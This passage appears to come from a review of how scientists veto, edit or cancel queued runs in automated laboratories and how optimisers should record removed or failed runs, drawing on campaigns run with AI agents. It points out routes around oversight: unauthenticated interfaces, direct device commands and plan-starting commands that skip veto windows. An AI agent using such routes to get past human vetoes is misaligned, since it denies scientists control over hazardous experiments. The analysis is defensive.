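According to Bluesky, the lock is a courtesy between users, not a security measure. Real restrictions depend on how programs connect to the server. In a small set-up, they can connect directly over the local network without logging in, so any program that can reach the server can clear the queue. They can instead connect through a web server that checks each user's identity and limits them to certain commands. A laboratory could use this to let an agent add runs but not restart a queue that a person has stopped.

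Permissions can also limit which experiments a user may run. According to Bluesky's *Introduction*, a laboratory can put users into groups and decide which plans and devices each group may use. An agent's group might be allowed to scan a sample but not to heat it. If the agent needs the heater, someone can write a heating plan that rejects temperatures above 70 °C and allow the agent only that plan.

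These controls work only on runs that pass through the queue. One Queue Server command starts a plan immediately without queueing it, provided the server is idle, and another uploads a Python script that can also start a plan. Runs started in these ways have no veto window, so a laboratory that relies on vetoes should withhold both commands from its agents.

Shutting down the agent also doesn't stop the runs it has already queued. The Queue Server is meant to keep working if the program that filled the queue crashes, and the queue survives a restart of the manager. This protects a night's measurements from a software fault.

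### AlabOS and the A-Lab

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic powders and identifies them by X-ray diffraction. *AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that runs the lab, which had processed more than 2,500 samples in about a year. A scientist submits an experiment as a graph of tasks, where an arrow from one task to another means the first must finish before the second can start. The software has no single ordered list of runs.

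One of their examples has 16 samples. A single task weighs and mixes the powders for all of them. Three heating tasks follow, for batches of four, four and eight samples. Each sample then has its own grinding, diffraction and storage tasks, for a total of 1 + 3 + (16 × 3) = 52 tasks.

When a task is ready, it requests the devices and sample positions it needs. Each request has a priority from 1 to 100, with a default of 20. The software generally grants the request with the highest priority first, and the oldest first among equals. If one heating task has waited an hour for a furnace at priority 20 and another arrives at priority 50, the second task gets the next free furnace, but it can't take one from a task that is already using it. The priority is set when the request is made, and Fei and colleagues describe no command for changing it later, so it helps people plan the order of work but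 doesn't help much if they change their minds.

AlabOS lets operators cancel a task or a whole experiment from a web page. If a task has not started, AlabOS drops it. If the task is running, AlabOS raises an error inside it, and the task's own code determines how to halt without suddenly interrupting the robots. What happens to the sample therefore depends on that code. One heating task might let the robot unload the furnace first, while another might leave the samples inside.

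When a task fails with an error, the software marks the tasks that depend on it as cancelled. Cancelling a running task also raises an error, so it should have the same effect. If an operator cancels the heating of the batch of eight, the software also cancels the 24 later tasks for those samples, while work on the other eight samples continues. If the operator cancels the weighing, all 52 tasks are cancelled.

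This makes it hard to veto a single sample. If a scientist objects to one composition in the batch of eight, cancelling the heating task loses the other seven as well. The scientist can instead wait and cancel that sample's grinding task, but by then the powder has been through the furnace, which is too late if the objection was that it might give off a toxic gas when heated.

Fei and colleagues do not explain what happens to a cancelled experiment's samples. After an error that the software cannot resolve, operators remove the affected samples, reset the equipment and let the remaining work continue. They probably have to do the same after a cancellation. Somebody should check promptly, because AlabOS releases a task's devices for other work as soon as the task ends, even if it failed. The database still records where each sample is, which should keep the software from sending another sample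 to the same place as long as the record is correct.

Operators can also withdraw a device from service, and AlabOS then assigns it no new tasks. If a laboratory has only one diffractometer, withdrawing it holds back every diffraction measurement without cancelling any, while the robots continue weighing and heating. Withdrawing a furnace to prevent a worrying run may not work, because a task can specify either a particular furnace or any furnace of a certain type. In the second case, the software will pick another furnace.

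When a robot arm is stuck or a container is empty, a task can also send the operators a message with a list of options, then continue according to their choice. The message appears on the web page and can also go out by Slack or email. The A-Lab uses this for faults and for manual steps such as heating samples in an outside furnace. A programmer could use the same feature to request approval before an expensive or hazardous step, which would let a person veto that step even though the software has no general queue editor.

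### Other scheduling software

The Experiment Orchestration System (EOS), from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, lets people submit or cancel a task, an experiment or a whole campaign, and they set a priority when they submit it. EOS offers two schedulers. The "greedy" one starts each task as soon as its equipment is free and uses priority only to break ties, so giving an urgent experiment top priority may change little. The other plans all the experiments together, and priority affects the order in which they finish.

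EOS's documentation also warns that its interface has no authentication, so anyone who can reach it over the network can submit or cancel a campaign. They can also send commands straight to a device, bypassing the scheduler and its checks. A person can also reserve equipment. *The Experiment Orchestration System (EOS)*, by Angelopoulos, Baykal and colleagues, explains that each device belongs to one owner at a time, and that the owner can be a human. While a person holds a device, no task can have it.

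At TRIUMF, the Canadian particle accelerator centre, a program called autorun reads its runs from a plan file. According to TRIUMF, people can disable and re-enable the program, and other software can make it reload the file. To remove a run, a person would presumably delete it from the file and trigger a reload. This avoids shifting positions, but two people editing the file at once could overwrite each other's changes.

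Published overviews of three other systems focus on setting up and monitoring work, and none explains how to withdraw a queued run. Springer Nature Communities' *Behind IvoryOS* describes a web page on which scientists build workflows from blocks, run them and monitor them. According to *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026), scientists using ChemOS 2.0 submit a job by uploading a parameter file and look up the results later. In *Accelerating drug discovery with Artificial*, Fehlis, Mandel and colleagues (2025) describe their company's commercial scheduler, which coordinates instruments, robots and staff.

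A dash in the table means "unknown", not "impossible". The last row is based on short overviews, so a laboratory considering one of those systems should ask for a demonstration.

| System | Pause | Reorder | Edit a waiting run | Remove a waiting run | Who may do it | Run in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue Server | The queue or the current run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anyone on a direct connection; authorised users through the web server | Finishes unless somebody pauses or ends it |
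| AlabOS | Single devices | By priority, set in advance | — | By task or experiment | Operators | The task's code determines how it halts |
| EOS | — | By priority, set at submission | — | By task, experiment or campaign | Anyone who can reach the interface | — |
| autorun | The whole program | Probably through the plan file | Probably through the plan file | Probably through the plan file | — | — |
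| IvoryOS, ChemOS 2.0, Artificial | — | — | — | — | — | — |

The Queue Server gives people by far the finest control, but its scheduling is also the simplest, because it runs one plan at a time on one set of equipment. In AlabOS, moving one task forward can affect every other task that needs the same robot or furnace. Cancelling and resubmitting works in place of editing as long as nothing has started, but once a robot has weighed the powders, resubmitting means weighing them again.

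### Campaigns with an empty queue

A queue editor is of little use in many campaigns because the queue is nearly always empty. An optimiser that proposes one run at a time needs the result of Run 1 before it can choose Run 2, so there is nothing to edit while Run 1 is in progress. Run 2 then starts almost as soon as the optimiser proposes it, as wells did in the Toronto campaign when the instrument was idle.

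Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz demonstrated a campaign of this kind in a simulated laboratory. They asked an AI agent to submit to EOS a campaign of 30 colour-mixing experiments, run one at a time, to match a colour close to black. The agent needs a person's approval for every operation that changes something, but submitting a whole campaign counts as one operation. One approval therefore covered all 30 experiments, which the optimiser chose without going back to the agent.

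Suppose each of the 30 runs in such a campaign took 30 minutes and spent two seconds in the queue. The campaign would last 15 hours, but people could veto waiting runs for only one minute in total, split into 30 two-second windows that are too short for anyone to supervise the campaign that way.

Running several experiments at once doesn't necessarily give people time to veto them. EOS's colour-mixing example allows three at a time, but the simulated laboratory has three mixers, so all three can start almost immediately. Runs wait only when the optimiser proposes more than the equipment can take. If it proposes four 30-minute runs at once for a single reactor, three have to wait, and people have 90 minutes to veto the last one. However, the optimiser chooses that fourth run without knowing the results of the first three.

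The opening of a campaign is often an exception. Before it has any results, an optimiser usually spreads its first runs evenly over the permitted range. In the 30-run campaign, these were the first ten runs. Since they don't depend on any result, the software could in principle list all ten for a scientist to review before the campaign starts, but it could not list the other 20 in advance.

For those 20, a person has to control what the optimiser may propose. In EOS, a short file defines the minimum and maximum for each setting, as EOS's *Campaigns* shows. In the colour-mixing example, the mixer's speed can range from 100 to 200 and the volume of each of four colours from 0 to 25. If the mixture splashes at speeds above 150, lowering the upper limit to 150 rules out every splashing run, including those nobody would have caught in two seconds.

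Separate limits on each colour can also rule out harmless mixtures. Suppose the beaker overflows when the four volumes add up to more than 60. A scientist using separate limits would have to cap each colour at 15, which would exclude 25 of cyan alone. A limit on the total excludes only the mixtures that overflow. EOS's file has a place for such constraints, but it is empty in the example.

EOS checks settings a second time when a task runs, comparing them with any minimum and maximum set for that type of task. This check doesn't depend on the optimiser, so if someone mistakenly allows a speed of 3,000 in the optimiser's file, EOS should still reject that speed for a mixing task with a maximum of 2,000.

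Changing the limits during a campaign is harder. EOS reads the file when it creates the optimiser for a campaign, so a new limit probably takes effect only from the next campaign. A scientist who finds at run 12 that the mixture splashes may have to cancel the campaign and submit a new one with a lower limit.

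## What should the optimiser be told when a run is removed or changed?

Removing a run from the queue changes what the equipment does next, but the optimiser works from its own record of proposals and results. Unless someone updates that record, the optimiser may keep accounting for a result that will never arrive, or propose the same run again. A wrong update can be worse than no update, because it may affect every later choice.

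### How Bayesian optimisation picks a run

Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to give a mean (its best estimate of the result) and an uncertainty for any untried setting. A selection rule, called an acquisition function, scores the untried settings, and the optimiser proposes the one with the highest score.

One simple rule scores each setting by adding twice the uncertainty to the predicted mean. Suppose the model predicts a yield of 60 ± 2% at 62 °C and 55 ± 6% at 90 °C. The scores are 60 + 2 × 2 = 64 and 55 + 2 × 6 = 67, so the optimiser proposes 90 °C. The predicted yield is lower there, but a very good result is more likely. Another common rule, expected improvement, scores each setting by its average predicted gain over the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero.

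Proposed runs that have no result yet are called pending points. If the optimiser has no list of them, it will probably propose them again, because its data haven't changed and the same settings still score highest. *Asynchronous Workflows*, in the documentation for the open-source optimisation library BayBE, gives an example with ten proposed runs. Five have finished, so a program enters their results, lists the other five as pending and asks for ten more. The program has to supply the pending list with each request. Some of BayBE's simpler methods, such as random selection, ignore the list and show a warning.

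A Gaussian process can account for a pending run before the result arrives because, for a given model, the uncertainty depends on where the measurements are, not on their values. The optimiser can therefore reduce the uncertainty around a pending run immediately, which steers the next proposals elsewhere. This is useful if a result is coming, but not if somebody has removed the run.

### The 180° droplets

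A contact angle is the angle at which the edge of a droplet meets the surface beneath it. The more the liquid spreads, the smaller the angle. In a campaign described in *La Agente Óptima*, an operator asked an AI agent to find a mixture of water, ethanol and a detergent with a contact angle within one degree of 65°. The RAISE platform mixed the liquids and measured the droplets. BayBE chose most of the mixtures, one at a time, and the operator approved the runs a few at a time.

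The campaign's program recorded an angle of 180° for every failure. This is the theoretical maximum, for a liquid that doesn't wet the surface at all.

The two starting mixtures measured 71.4° and 72.7°, and the optimiser soon found a mixture without ethanol that measured 70.3°. It then proposed 60% ethanol, which RAISE could not make from its stock solutions, so the program recorded 180°. The next eight suggestions contained less than 20% ethanol, and none beat 70.3°.

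The operator then specified that RAISE could guarantee mixtures only up to 50% ethanol, a limit the original instructions had left out. The agent started a second campaign with the new limit and the 13 real measurements, without the false one. Within two runs, the optimiser found a mixture with 32% ethanol that measured 68.6°. This suggests that the false value had been hindering the search, although the limit had also changed and there were only two runs.

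Two of the next five runs, both with 30 to 36% ethanol, returned no angle. RAISE could make these mixtures, but a backlight had shifted slightly and the software couldn't trace the droplets' outlines. The program repeated its earlier mistake and recorded 180° for both. This was worse than before because the mixtures were close to the one with the best result so far.

The agent reviewed the data and identified the 180° values as the problem. With the operator's approval, it started a third campaign from the 18 distinct valid measurements in the first two. The new program would retry a failed measurement up to twice, then drop it without entering a value. No measurements failed in the next five runs, so this rule remains untested. The best of the five runs gave 68.1°, and a final run at 50% ethanol gave 67.8°. The agent concluded that 65° was probably out of reach with these ingredients, and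 recommended repeating the best mixture before relying on that conclusion.

It is hard to tell whether the third campaign found anything better. Three measurements of one mixture had given 73.6°, 73.4° and 71.4°, so a gain of half a degree could easily be noise. The eight runs below 20% ethanol, out of 27 in the session, were a clearer loss, but a small one because RAISE can measure about one angle a minute. With 30-minute reactions, eight runs would have taken four hours.

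Nobody told the agent about the backlight during the campaign. It removed the two failed measurements from the optimiser's data, but when it chose the final mixture, it still avoided high detergent concentrations because the failures had occurred there. A note saying "backlight moved" might have prevented this.

### How far one false value reaches

A simplified model with ethanol as the only variable shows how a false value spreads. Suppose the model predicts 75° everywhere before it has any data. It assumes that the angles of two mixtures whose ethanol content differs by d percentage points have this correlation:

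k(d) = exp(−d² ÷ (2 × 10²))

This is the squared-exponential kernel. The 10 is the length scale, which sets how quickly mixtures stop resembling each other. After one measurement y, which the model treats as free of noise, the prediction at distance d is:

predicted angle = 75 + k(d) × (y − 75)

The variance, which is the square of the uncertainty, falls to this share of its original value:

remaining variance = 1 − k(d)²

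If y is a false 180°, then y − 75 = 105. At a distance of 5, k is about 0.88, so the prediction rises by about 93°, to 168°.

| Distance from the false value | k | Rise in the prediction | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.88 | 93° | 22% |
| 10 points | 0.61 | 64° | 63% |
| 20 points | 0.14 | 14° | 98% |
| 30 points | 0.01 | 1° | Almost 100% |

A false value of 180° at 33% ethanol would therefore make mixtures at 28% and 38% look hopeless. Even at 13% and 53%, it would raise the prediction from 75° to 89°.

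However, this model doesn't explain why the RAISE optimiser stayed below 20% after a false value at 60%. At a distance of 40 points, the prediction would rise by less than a tenth of a degree, compared with 43° if the length scale were 30. The real model used a different kernel, and each result probably affected predictions farther away than in this example. The optimiser may also have stayed at low ethanol partly because its best result was there. Optimisers usually estimate the length scale from the data, so a false value can distort that estimate too.

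The formula for the remaining variance doesn't contain y, so if a person strikes a run but it stays on the pending list, the model's uncertainty around it shrinks as much as if somebody had measured it. Five points away, the variance drops to 22% of its original value, so an uncertainty of ±10° becomes ±4.7°. The optimiser will then tend to avoid a region that nobody has tested. This is harder to spot than a false 180° because there is no strange number in the data.

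### What to record in each case

A vetoed run has no result, so the optimiser should receive no number for it. Somebody should take the run off the pending list and write down the reason. If the reason was temporary, such as a colleague needing the reactor, the optimiser should be allowed to propose the run again. If the problem was the setting itself, it should become a limit on what the optimiser can propose.

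Some runs are infeasible, like the mixture with 60% ethanol, and retrying them is pointless. If people know where the limit lies, they should enter it as a constraint on what the optimiser may propose. Otherwise, some software lets them label the run as a failure instead of inventing a score. In DeepHyper's *Constrained Black-Box Optimization with Custom Sampler*, the optimiser learns from these labels to avoid infeasible points.

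When a measurement fails, the result is missing, not bad. The same settings may well work next time, so the laboratory should retry the run a limited number of times. But a terrible result isn't necessarily a failed measurement. In the flow-chemistry campaign in *La Agente Óptima*, the first valid run returned a yield of exactly zero. The operator asked the agent to investigate, and it found a strong signal elsewhere in the raw spectrum but no peak where the product should have appeared, so the instrument had worked and the zero was real. The optimiser needs such a zero because it shows where the reaction fails.

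A run that somebody stopped early may have produced useful data, but not for the experiment the optimiser suggested. If somebody stops a 30-minute reaction after 12 minutes, entering its yield as a 30-minute yield would make the reaction temperature look worse than it is. Bluesky's "success" label doesn't show that a run was completed, since stopped runs can carry it too. If a run involves several separate measurements, the finished ones can still be used. BayBE accepts a blank for each missing measurement, although some ways of combining several goals into one score require every measurement.

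For an edited run, the optimiser needs the settings the equipment actually used. If a scientist changes Run 3 from 80 to 70 °C in Bluesky's Queue Server, the run keeps its identifier, so a program that matches results to proposals by identifier could record the 70 °C yield as an 80 °C result. RAISE's interface guards against this kind of error by checking that the mixture it gets back matches the one it requested. The edited setting may also fall outside the campaign's limits. ailitw (2023) reported in *Out-of-design trials may cause repeated trials* that such runs can lead Ax, Meta's optimisation library, to repeat its suggestions.

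### The commands in Ax and BayBE

Ax calls a run a trial and gives it a status. According to Meta's *Source code for ax.api.client*, Ax may propose a "failed" trial again, but not an "abandoned" or "early-stopped" one. If a scientist vetoes a run only because the reactor is busy, the right status is therefore "failed", even though nothing has failed, because "abandoned" means that those settings should not be tried again.

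BayBE's guide describes no comparable statuses. A run is pending if the laboratory's program lists it as pending, so the program must do most of the tracking of each run's status.

| What happened | In Ax | In BayBE |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoed for a temporary reason | Mark as failed | Take off the pending list |
| Infeasible, or vetoed because of its settings | Mark as abandoned and add a constraint | Take off the pending list and narrow the limits |
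| Measurement failed | Mark as failed, with the reason | Take off the pending list and enter no value |
| Stopped halfway | Mark as early-stopped if the data are usable; otherwise as failed to allow a repeat, or abandoned to prevent one | Enter the finished measurements and leave the others blank |
| Ran with edited settings | Add a new trial with the actual settings and close the original | Enter the result with the actual settings |

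Ax marks a trial as "running" as soon as it proposes it, even if the run will wait in the scheduler's queue for hours. An older version of Meta's *Source code for ax.core.base_trial* includes an optional time limit after which Ax marks an unfinished trial as failed. If the limit is one hour and somebody pauses the queue for two, Ax will mark the waiting runs as failed and may propose them again while the originals are still queued.

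In the current version of Ax, the standard command for marking a trial as failed accepts a reason, but the one for abandoning a trial does not. Ax's older interface accepts a reason for abandonment, but the developers plan to remove that interface. Abandonment seems to need a reason more than failure does, since it is the permanent decision and the one people are more likely to question later. Until the standard command accepts a reason for abandonment, a laboratory should record the reasons in its own log.

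### Why a vetoed run comes back

A veto adds no data, so the model's predictions and the rule's scores don't change, and the optimiser proposes the same run again.

Lightrun's *Excluding certain parameter values from future trials by abandoning them* reproduces an old report of this from an Ax user. The user wanted to find the cheapest number of computers, from 1 to 16, for a task that needed the memory of at least four. The user's program abandoned any smaller number that Ax proposed. Ax proposed three computers, then one, and finally two computers nine times in a row, so 11 of its 16 proposals were unusable.

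The repetition was a bug, which Ax's developers have since fixed. Even without the bug, a ban on using two computers would not have stopped Ax from proposing one or three. A maintainer advised the user to enter known limits as constraints. Setting a minimum of four computers would have made every proposal usable.

A ban on a single point is even weaker on a continuous scale. If a scientist abandons a run at 80 °C because the solvent boils at 78 °C, the optimiser can still propose 79.9 °C. In the older version of Ax, according to Meta, abandoned trials also count as pending points. This probably makes nearby settings less attractive, but it does so by making the model overconfident, as in the contact-angle example, and gives the optimiser no information that those settings are dangerous. An upper limit of 77 °C would rule out every temperature at which the solvent boils.

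Ax can now also learn from abandoned trials. *AddFeasibility transform* (sunnyshen321, 2025), which Meta merged in March 2026, gives each abandoned trial a viability score of 0 and every other trial a score of 1. The optimiser then favours settings that are likely enough to be viable. This suits a limit that nobody knows in advance, such as the concentration at which a product starts to clog the tubing.

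The change also makes the choice of status more important. When the feature is on, marking a run "abandoned" because the reactor is busy makes Ax avoid similar settings, even though the chemistry may be fine. A laboratory should check whether the feature is on before using "abandoned" for ordinary vetoes.

Invented scores can also help an optimiser learn a limit, but they have drawbacks. *La Agente Óptima* describes a computer search for porous crystals in which most combinations of building blocks were impossible to construct. The program gave impossible combinations a score of zero. Only one of the first nine candidates was possible, but 14 of the 21 that the optimiser then chose were. The agent later replaced the search space with a list of 109 possible crystals, which worked better than the zeros, and all 50 further evaluations succeeded. The zeros were less harmful than RAISE's 180°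 values because each marked an impossible combination, whereas two of RAISE's three false values belonged to mixtures that the platform could make.

In Ax, as in EOS, adding a constraint may mean starting a new campaign, because the current Ax interface does not let users configure an experiment twice. The laboratory can then copy the valid results into the new campaign, as the agent did at RAISE. Those measurements are as good as before, as they were when the operator of the flow-chemistry campaign changed its goal.

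The runs still in the queue also need to be reviewed. If the optimiser chose Run 4 while Run 3 was pending, it probably placed Run 4 away from Run 3 to avoid measuring the same region twice. Once a scientist removes Run 3, Run 4 may no longer be the best choice. If there is time, the scientist can withdraw Run 4 and ask the optimiser for a new proposal.

### Do people's deletions bias the data?

One objection to vetoes is that people veto runs they expect to fail. If a chemist is sure that nothing works above 90 °C and vetoes every run above that temperature, the campaign will never produce evidence against that opinion.

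The effect of a veto depends on its timing. A veto before the run leaves a gap in the data but doesn't make the other results wrong. As long as nobody leaves the run on the pending list, the model's uncertainty above 90 °C stays high, as it should. The campaign could still miss the best conditions if they lie in that gap.

Deleting a result after seeing it is worse. Suppose five repeats of a run give yields of 52, 57, 60, 63 and 68%, averaging 60%. If the chemist discards the two lowest as suspicious, the average rises to about 64%. The remaining results also look more consistent than they should, because their range has shrunk from 16 percentage points to 8.

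Failed measurements can cause the same bias unintentionally. If software has trouble tracing the flattest droplets, the missing angles will mostly be small and the average will be too high. At RAISE the main cause of failure was the backlight, so dropping the two failed measurements was probably harmless, but the agent dropped them without knowing the cause.

These are reasons to remove results carefully, but some still need to be removed. RAISE's false values distorted the search far more than two blanks would have. A laboratory can limit the bias by deciding in advance when to discard a result and applying the rule as strictly to good results as to bad ones. It should also keep discarded results in the raw record so that somebody can restore them.

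Reasons and constraints don't remove the bias, but they make it visible. A colleague can test the constraint "no runs above 90 °C, because the product is expected to decompose" with a single run at 95 °C, if that is safe, but would find it much harder to check fourteen unexplained deletions.

Saving the model's prediction with each veto would help. The optimisation service in *La Agente Óptima* records the predicted result and its uncertainty for each suggestion the model makes. If the model predicted a yield of 70 ± 15% for a run that a chemist vetoed as hopeless, that run would be worth reconsidering.

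## What have people changed during real campaigns, and did it help?

In three campaigns published in 2026, people changed limits, goals, measuring conditions and instructions. The accounts contain little evidence of interventions such as pressing an emergency stop or cancelling a queued run. The change that most clearly helped came after someone looked at an instrument's raw signal and realised that the instrument was understating the best results. Most of the other changes are hard to judge because nobody ran the same campaign without them.

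### Measuring every well in Toronto

The researcher in the Toronto campaign used the controls only three times, all in the first 52 minutes, according to the log that Liu and colleagues published. The three actions appear to be switching the agent on, approving the campaign and raising the limit from 20 injections to 30.

Software blocked or delayed more of the agent's actions than people did. The agent made 465 tool calls in the campaign's main chat room, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them, all in the first 52 minutes.

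| Reason for refusing or deferring | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet switched the agent on | 1 |
| The queue was full | 1 |

None of these checks involves scientific judgement, so they can prevent an accidental duplicate but not a permitted but pointless injection. They do allow a person to decide. When the software blocked the injection because the agent was switched off, the agent posted its request in the chat room for the researcher to review.

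The full queue probably also gave the researcher plenty of time to veto the runs near the back, but Liu and colleagues don't report a veto.

The paper also leaves it unclear whether switching the agent off again would have halted the campaign. One passage describes the switch as controlling all autonomous operation, but another lists only two permissions it grants: registering plates and submitting single injections outside a campaign. The emergency stop clearly covers both cases, so a researcher in doubt should use that.

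The most consequential intervention, the request to measure every well, probably made no difference to the main finding. The well with potassium permanganate at the highest strength gave the strongest product signal, and the agent also identified it in every replay with a limit of eight or more injections. With a limit of 12 or more, it also ranked all six oxidant systems correctly. Measuring all 28 wells instead of 12 takes 16 more injections, or four hours at the simulation's assumed 15 minutes per injection.

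Those four hours did yield a complete set of measurements, which made the replays possible and gives chemists a fuller picture of how each oxidant behaves. But the request also meant the agent no longer had to decide which measurements to leave out, its most important choice. The physical campaign therefore can't show whether the agent chooses well when injections are scarce.

A later intervention failed. Two wells had produced no usable data, probably because the sample transfer had failed, and after the last injection the researcher asked for both to go back in the queue. The agent resubmitted one of them, but the software rejected it because somebody was operating the instrument directly through the manufacturer's program. The log contains no further injection of the other well. The campaign ended with data from 26 of the 28 wells, even though ten permitted injections were left.

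People also seem to have missed a chance to intervene. At its four strengths, from weakest to strongest, permanganate gave 30, 78, 27 and 100% of the best well's signal. The agent reinjected the second well during the campaign, but not the third, despite the odd drop there. Reinjecting the third well would have shown whether the measurement was at fault. Each condition had only one well, so a fresh reaction would have been needed to check the preparation. A chemist watching the results might well have asked for both.

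### A new goal after 20 runs

The RoboChem-Flex campaign used light to attach a trifluoromethyl group (one carbon and three fluorine atoms) to a molecule in a flow reactor. According to *La Agente Óptima*, the optimiser could vary seven settings, including the catalyst, reactor time and lamp brightness. The operator asked for a high yield and environmentally gentler conditions. The agent turned the second request into a "green score" out of 100, which fell as a run used more catalyst, reagents or light.

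The agent chose six varied runs to begin with, and the optimiser chose the next 14. The best yield in those 20 runs was 48.5%, with a green score of 82.5. Another run had a green score of 100 but yielded only 15.2%.

The operator then dropped the green score and asked for yield alone. The agent moved all 20 results into a new campaign with the new goal, and the next run gave a 58.8% yield, with a green score of 74.4. Two more runs did not beat that yield, and the campaign ended.

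The timing suggests that the change helped. An optimiser that rewards frugality may spend runs on low-yield conditions that there would be no reason to try if it rewarded only yield. But a jump in a single run is weak evidence. No earlier run was better on both goals than the 58.8% run, so the original optimiser might have proposed something similar without the change. A fair test would have continued the campaign from run 20 both with and without the change.

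Changing the goal at least took little extra work, because the old results stayed valid. Starting again with six varied runs would have added more than a quarter to the number of runs the campaign had needed so far. Changing the measurement itself takes much more work, as the Liverpool team found.

The campaign took 128 hours, and the robot was busy for 34 of them. Of the 94 idle hours, 45 went to a stop to prepare hardware, and most of the other 49 were at night. At about an hour and a half per valid run, those 49 hours would have been enough for about 33 more runs, if the reagents had lasted. The agent's thinking and tool use took only 2 hours and 16 minutes.

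Over the five days, the operator took 69 turns in the conversation with the agent, an average of three for each of the 23 valid runs. *La Agente Óptima* describes the operator's part as high-level oversight and necessary physical work. That may be fair, but the operator and the agent produced the result together.

### Investigating without a pause

The first run returned a yield of exactly zero, and the operator asked about it. The robot carried on with the next experiments while the agent copied the raw spectrum, estimated its background noise and confirmed that the instrument had made all 32 scans.

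Continuing to run experiments during the investigation was risky but sensible. If the instrument had been faulty, every run in the meantime would have been wasted too. Suppose the investigation and a run each take an hour, and there is a 20% chance that the instrument is at fault. Pausing loses an hour of robot time for certain, while continuing wastes 12 minutes on average. Pausing becomes the better choice if the sample is irreplaceable, if a fault could hurt somebody, or if the evidence already points to the instrument. A second unexplained zero would make an instrument fault much more likely, and the agent had a rule for halting after a streak of them.

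The investigation also required the raw signal, which the optimiser does not receive. Similarly, only a person in the room could notice the shifted backlight at RAISE, and in both campaigns someone had to think to look.

### A detector with a ceiling

Yeow, Xiao and colleagues describe the Liverpool campaign, in which people caught a larger measurement problem, in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*. The aim was to find mixtures that produce hydrogen from a water-based solution under light. A mobile robot carried vials between machines that filled, sealed, lit and analysed them. GPT-5.1, a language model, chose each vial's contents from a list of 25 ingredients. It worked in batches of 16, and each batch waited as a file in a folder until the robot's software started it.

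For the first 20 batches, each vial spent 60 minutes under the lamp. The best mixtures then made more hydrogen than the detector could measure properly. Above a reading of about 8.75 units, the peak in the raw signal began to split, and the resulting number was too low. The language model received only the numbers, so it could not detect the splitting.

A ceiling like this is especially harmful in a search for the best mixture, because it hides differences between the top candidates. Suppose one mixture produces 10 units of hydrogen in an hour and another produces 14, but the detector reads about 9 for both. The model would then rate them equally. With a quarter of the light, they would produce roughly 2.5 and 3.5 units, which the detector could easily distinguish.

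People examined the raw signals and shortened the illumination to 15 minutes for all later vials. They told the model about the ceiling, explained that yields would fall about fourfold, and suggested using the next three batches to remeasure the best mixtures. Those batches used 48 vials.

The first visible splitting was in sample 142. If the samples are numbered in order, that sample was in batch 9, and 11 more batches ran before the change. The failure was silent because nothing raised an error and the results looked valid. It affected only the strongest mixtures, but those mattered most.

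The change seems to have been worth the 48 vials it used. The best mixture under the longer illumination contained 0.5 millilitres of platinum solution. Within one batch of the remeasurements, the model was predicting that more platinum would help, and the best mixture at 15 minutes contained 1.25 millilitres. Part of that increase may come from the shorter time itself, since a mixture that starts fast does not necessarily keep going. Still, nobody could have compared the top mixtures reliably while the detector was saturated.

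The correction left the model with two sets of results that were not directly comparable, and the model mixed them up. In its summary after batch 29, it took the best recipe from the 60-minute experiments, which used 0.5 millilitres of platinum solution, as its starting point. According to Yeow and colleagues, this affected all the remaining batches, another 64 vials.

This is a drawback of changing conditions midway, and a clear instruction in the prompt did not prevent it. A safer approach would be to store the illumination time with every result and have a program select the results that apply, instead of relying on the model's memory. With a conventional optimiser, the laboratory could make illumination time an input, so that old results still inform the search without being mistaken for results obtained under the new conditions.

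### Going back and trying again

The Liverpool software saved a copy of the campaign's records after every batch, so people could return to an earlier state. They could restore a copy, which deleted everything later from the live record and left the campaign paused, or duplicate it and run two versions side by side. They could also add comments or documents before continuing. Going back changed only the data available to the model, since the used vials were gone.

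The team used this to redo the end of the campaign, running batches 30 to 33 again from the same first 29 batches but giving the model a new prompt. This is therefore one of the few interventions that can be compared with a run without it.

The new prompt didn't help much. Batch 30 again used the old platinum volume. The model corrected the error in its next summary, repeated it after batch 32, and used the old volume for all of batch 33. Both versions ended with the same best mixture. The shared batches may already have contained it, in which case neither version found anything better afterward.

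Yeow and colleagues attribute the repeated mistake to the limit on how much text the model could hold at once and to a data-analysis tool that sometimes failed to run. If they are right, a better-worded instruction was the wrong remedy because it addressed neither cause.

In a separate version, people reworded the instructions and also watched for failed analyses. Analyses failed in four of the ten batches (28, 31, 32 and 33), and each time somebody restarted the batch. The restarts presumably kept some vials from being wasted on poorly founded choices, but this version did not produce a better catalyst than the others.

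Some of the model's other mistakes would have been easy to veto. For example, batch 13 was identical to batch 12 because the analysis tool had failed. Repeats have some value in a noisy experiment, but the model had not planned these. A person could have compared the two files in a minute and could have freed 16 vials for something new.

An error in the model's arithmetic was harder to spot and did more damage. The model treated the platinum compound in one of its solutions as pure platinum, when only about 40% of the compound's mass was platinum. A mixture meant to contain 15% platinum would have contained about 6%. The model made this mistake before the first batch, and it affected every batch. Since both the chemists and the model eventually got better results with more platinum, correcting the error at the start might have saved many batches, and it would have taken much less work than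 reviewing hundreds of vials one by one.

The error log lists three major mistakes, meaning ones that affected later experiments, and five moderate ones. *La Agente Óptima*, which discusses the same study, calls the model's reasoning errors silent and notes that only human inspection caught them. This is a good reason to have a chemist read an agent's reasoning as well as its list of proposed runs, where the platinum error would have been nearly invisible.

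Correcting a result also helps only if the system choosing the experiments uses that result. *La Agente Óptima* cites a study by Gupta and colleagues in which shuffling the measured results left the performance of language-model agents essentially unchanged. The agents were apparently basing their choices on what they had learned in training. If so, correcting a false result may do little for such an agent, though it can immediately change what a Bayesian optimiser chooses next.

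### When people choose every run

The Liverpool team also tested the most drastic intervention, a human takeover. After batch 23, four people chose the next ten batches themselves instead of using the model's proposals. The versions run by the model continued from the same 23 batches with the same budget of 160 vials. Afterwards the team made the best mixture from each version 15 times.

| Who chose batches 24 to 33 | What people did | Hydrogen from the best mixture (micromoles per hour, mean ± standard deviation) |
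|---|---|---|
| Four chemists | Chose every vial | 126 ± 8 |
| Language model | Gave a new prompt for the last four batches | 117 ± 17 |
| Language model | Reworded the instructions and restarted four batches | 103 ± 15 |

The chemists' mixture was about 8% more productive than the better of the model's two mixtures, and it varied less from vial to vial. The chemists also explored more widely, with 88 different recipes compared with the model's 75 and 64.

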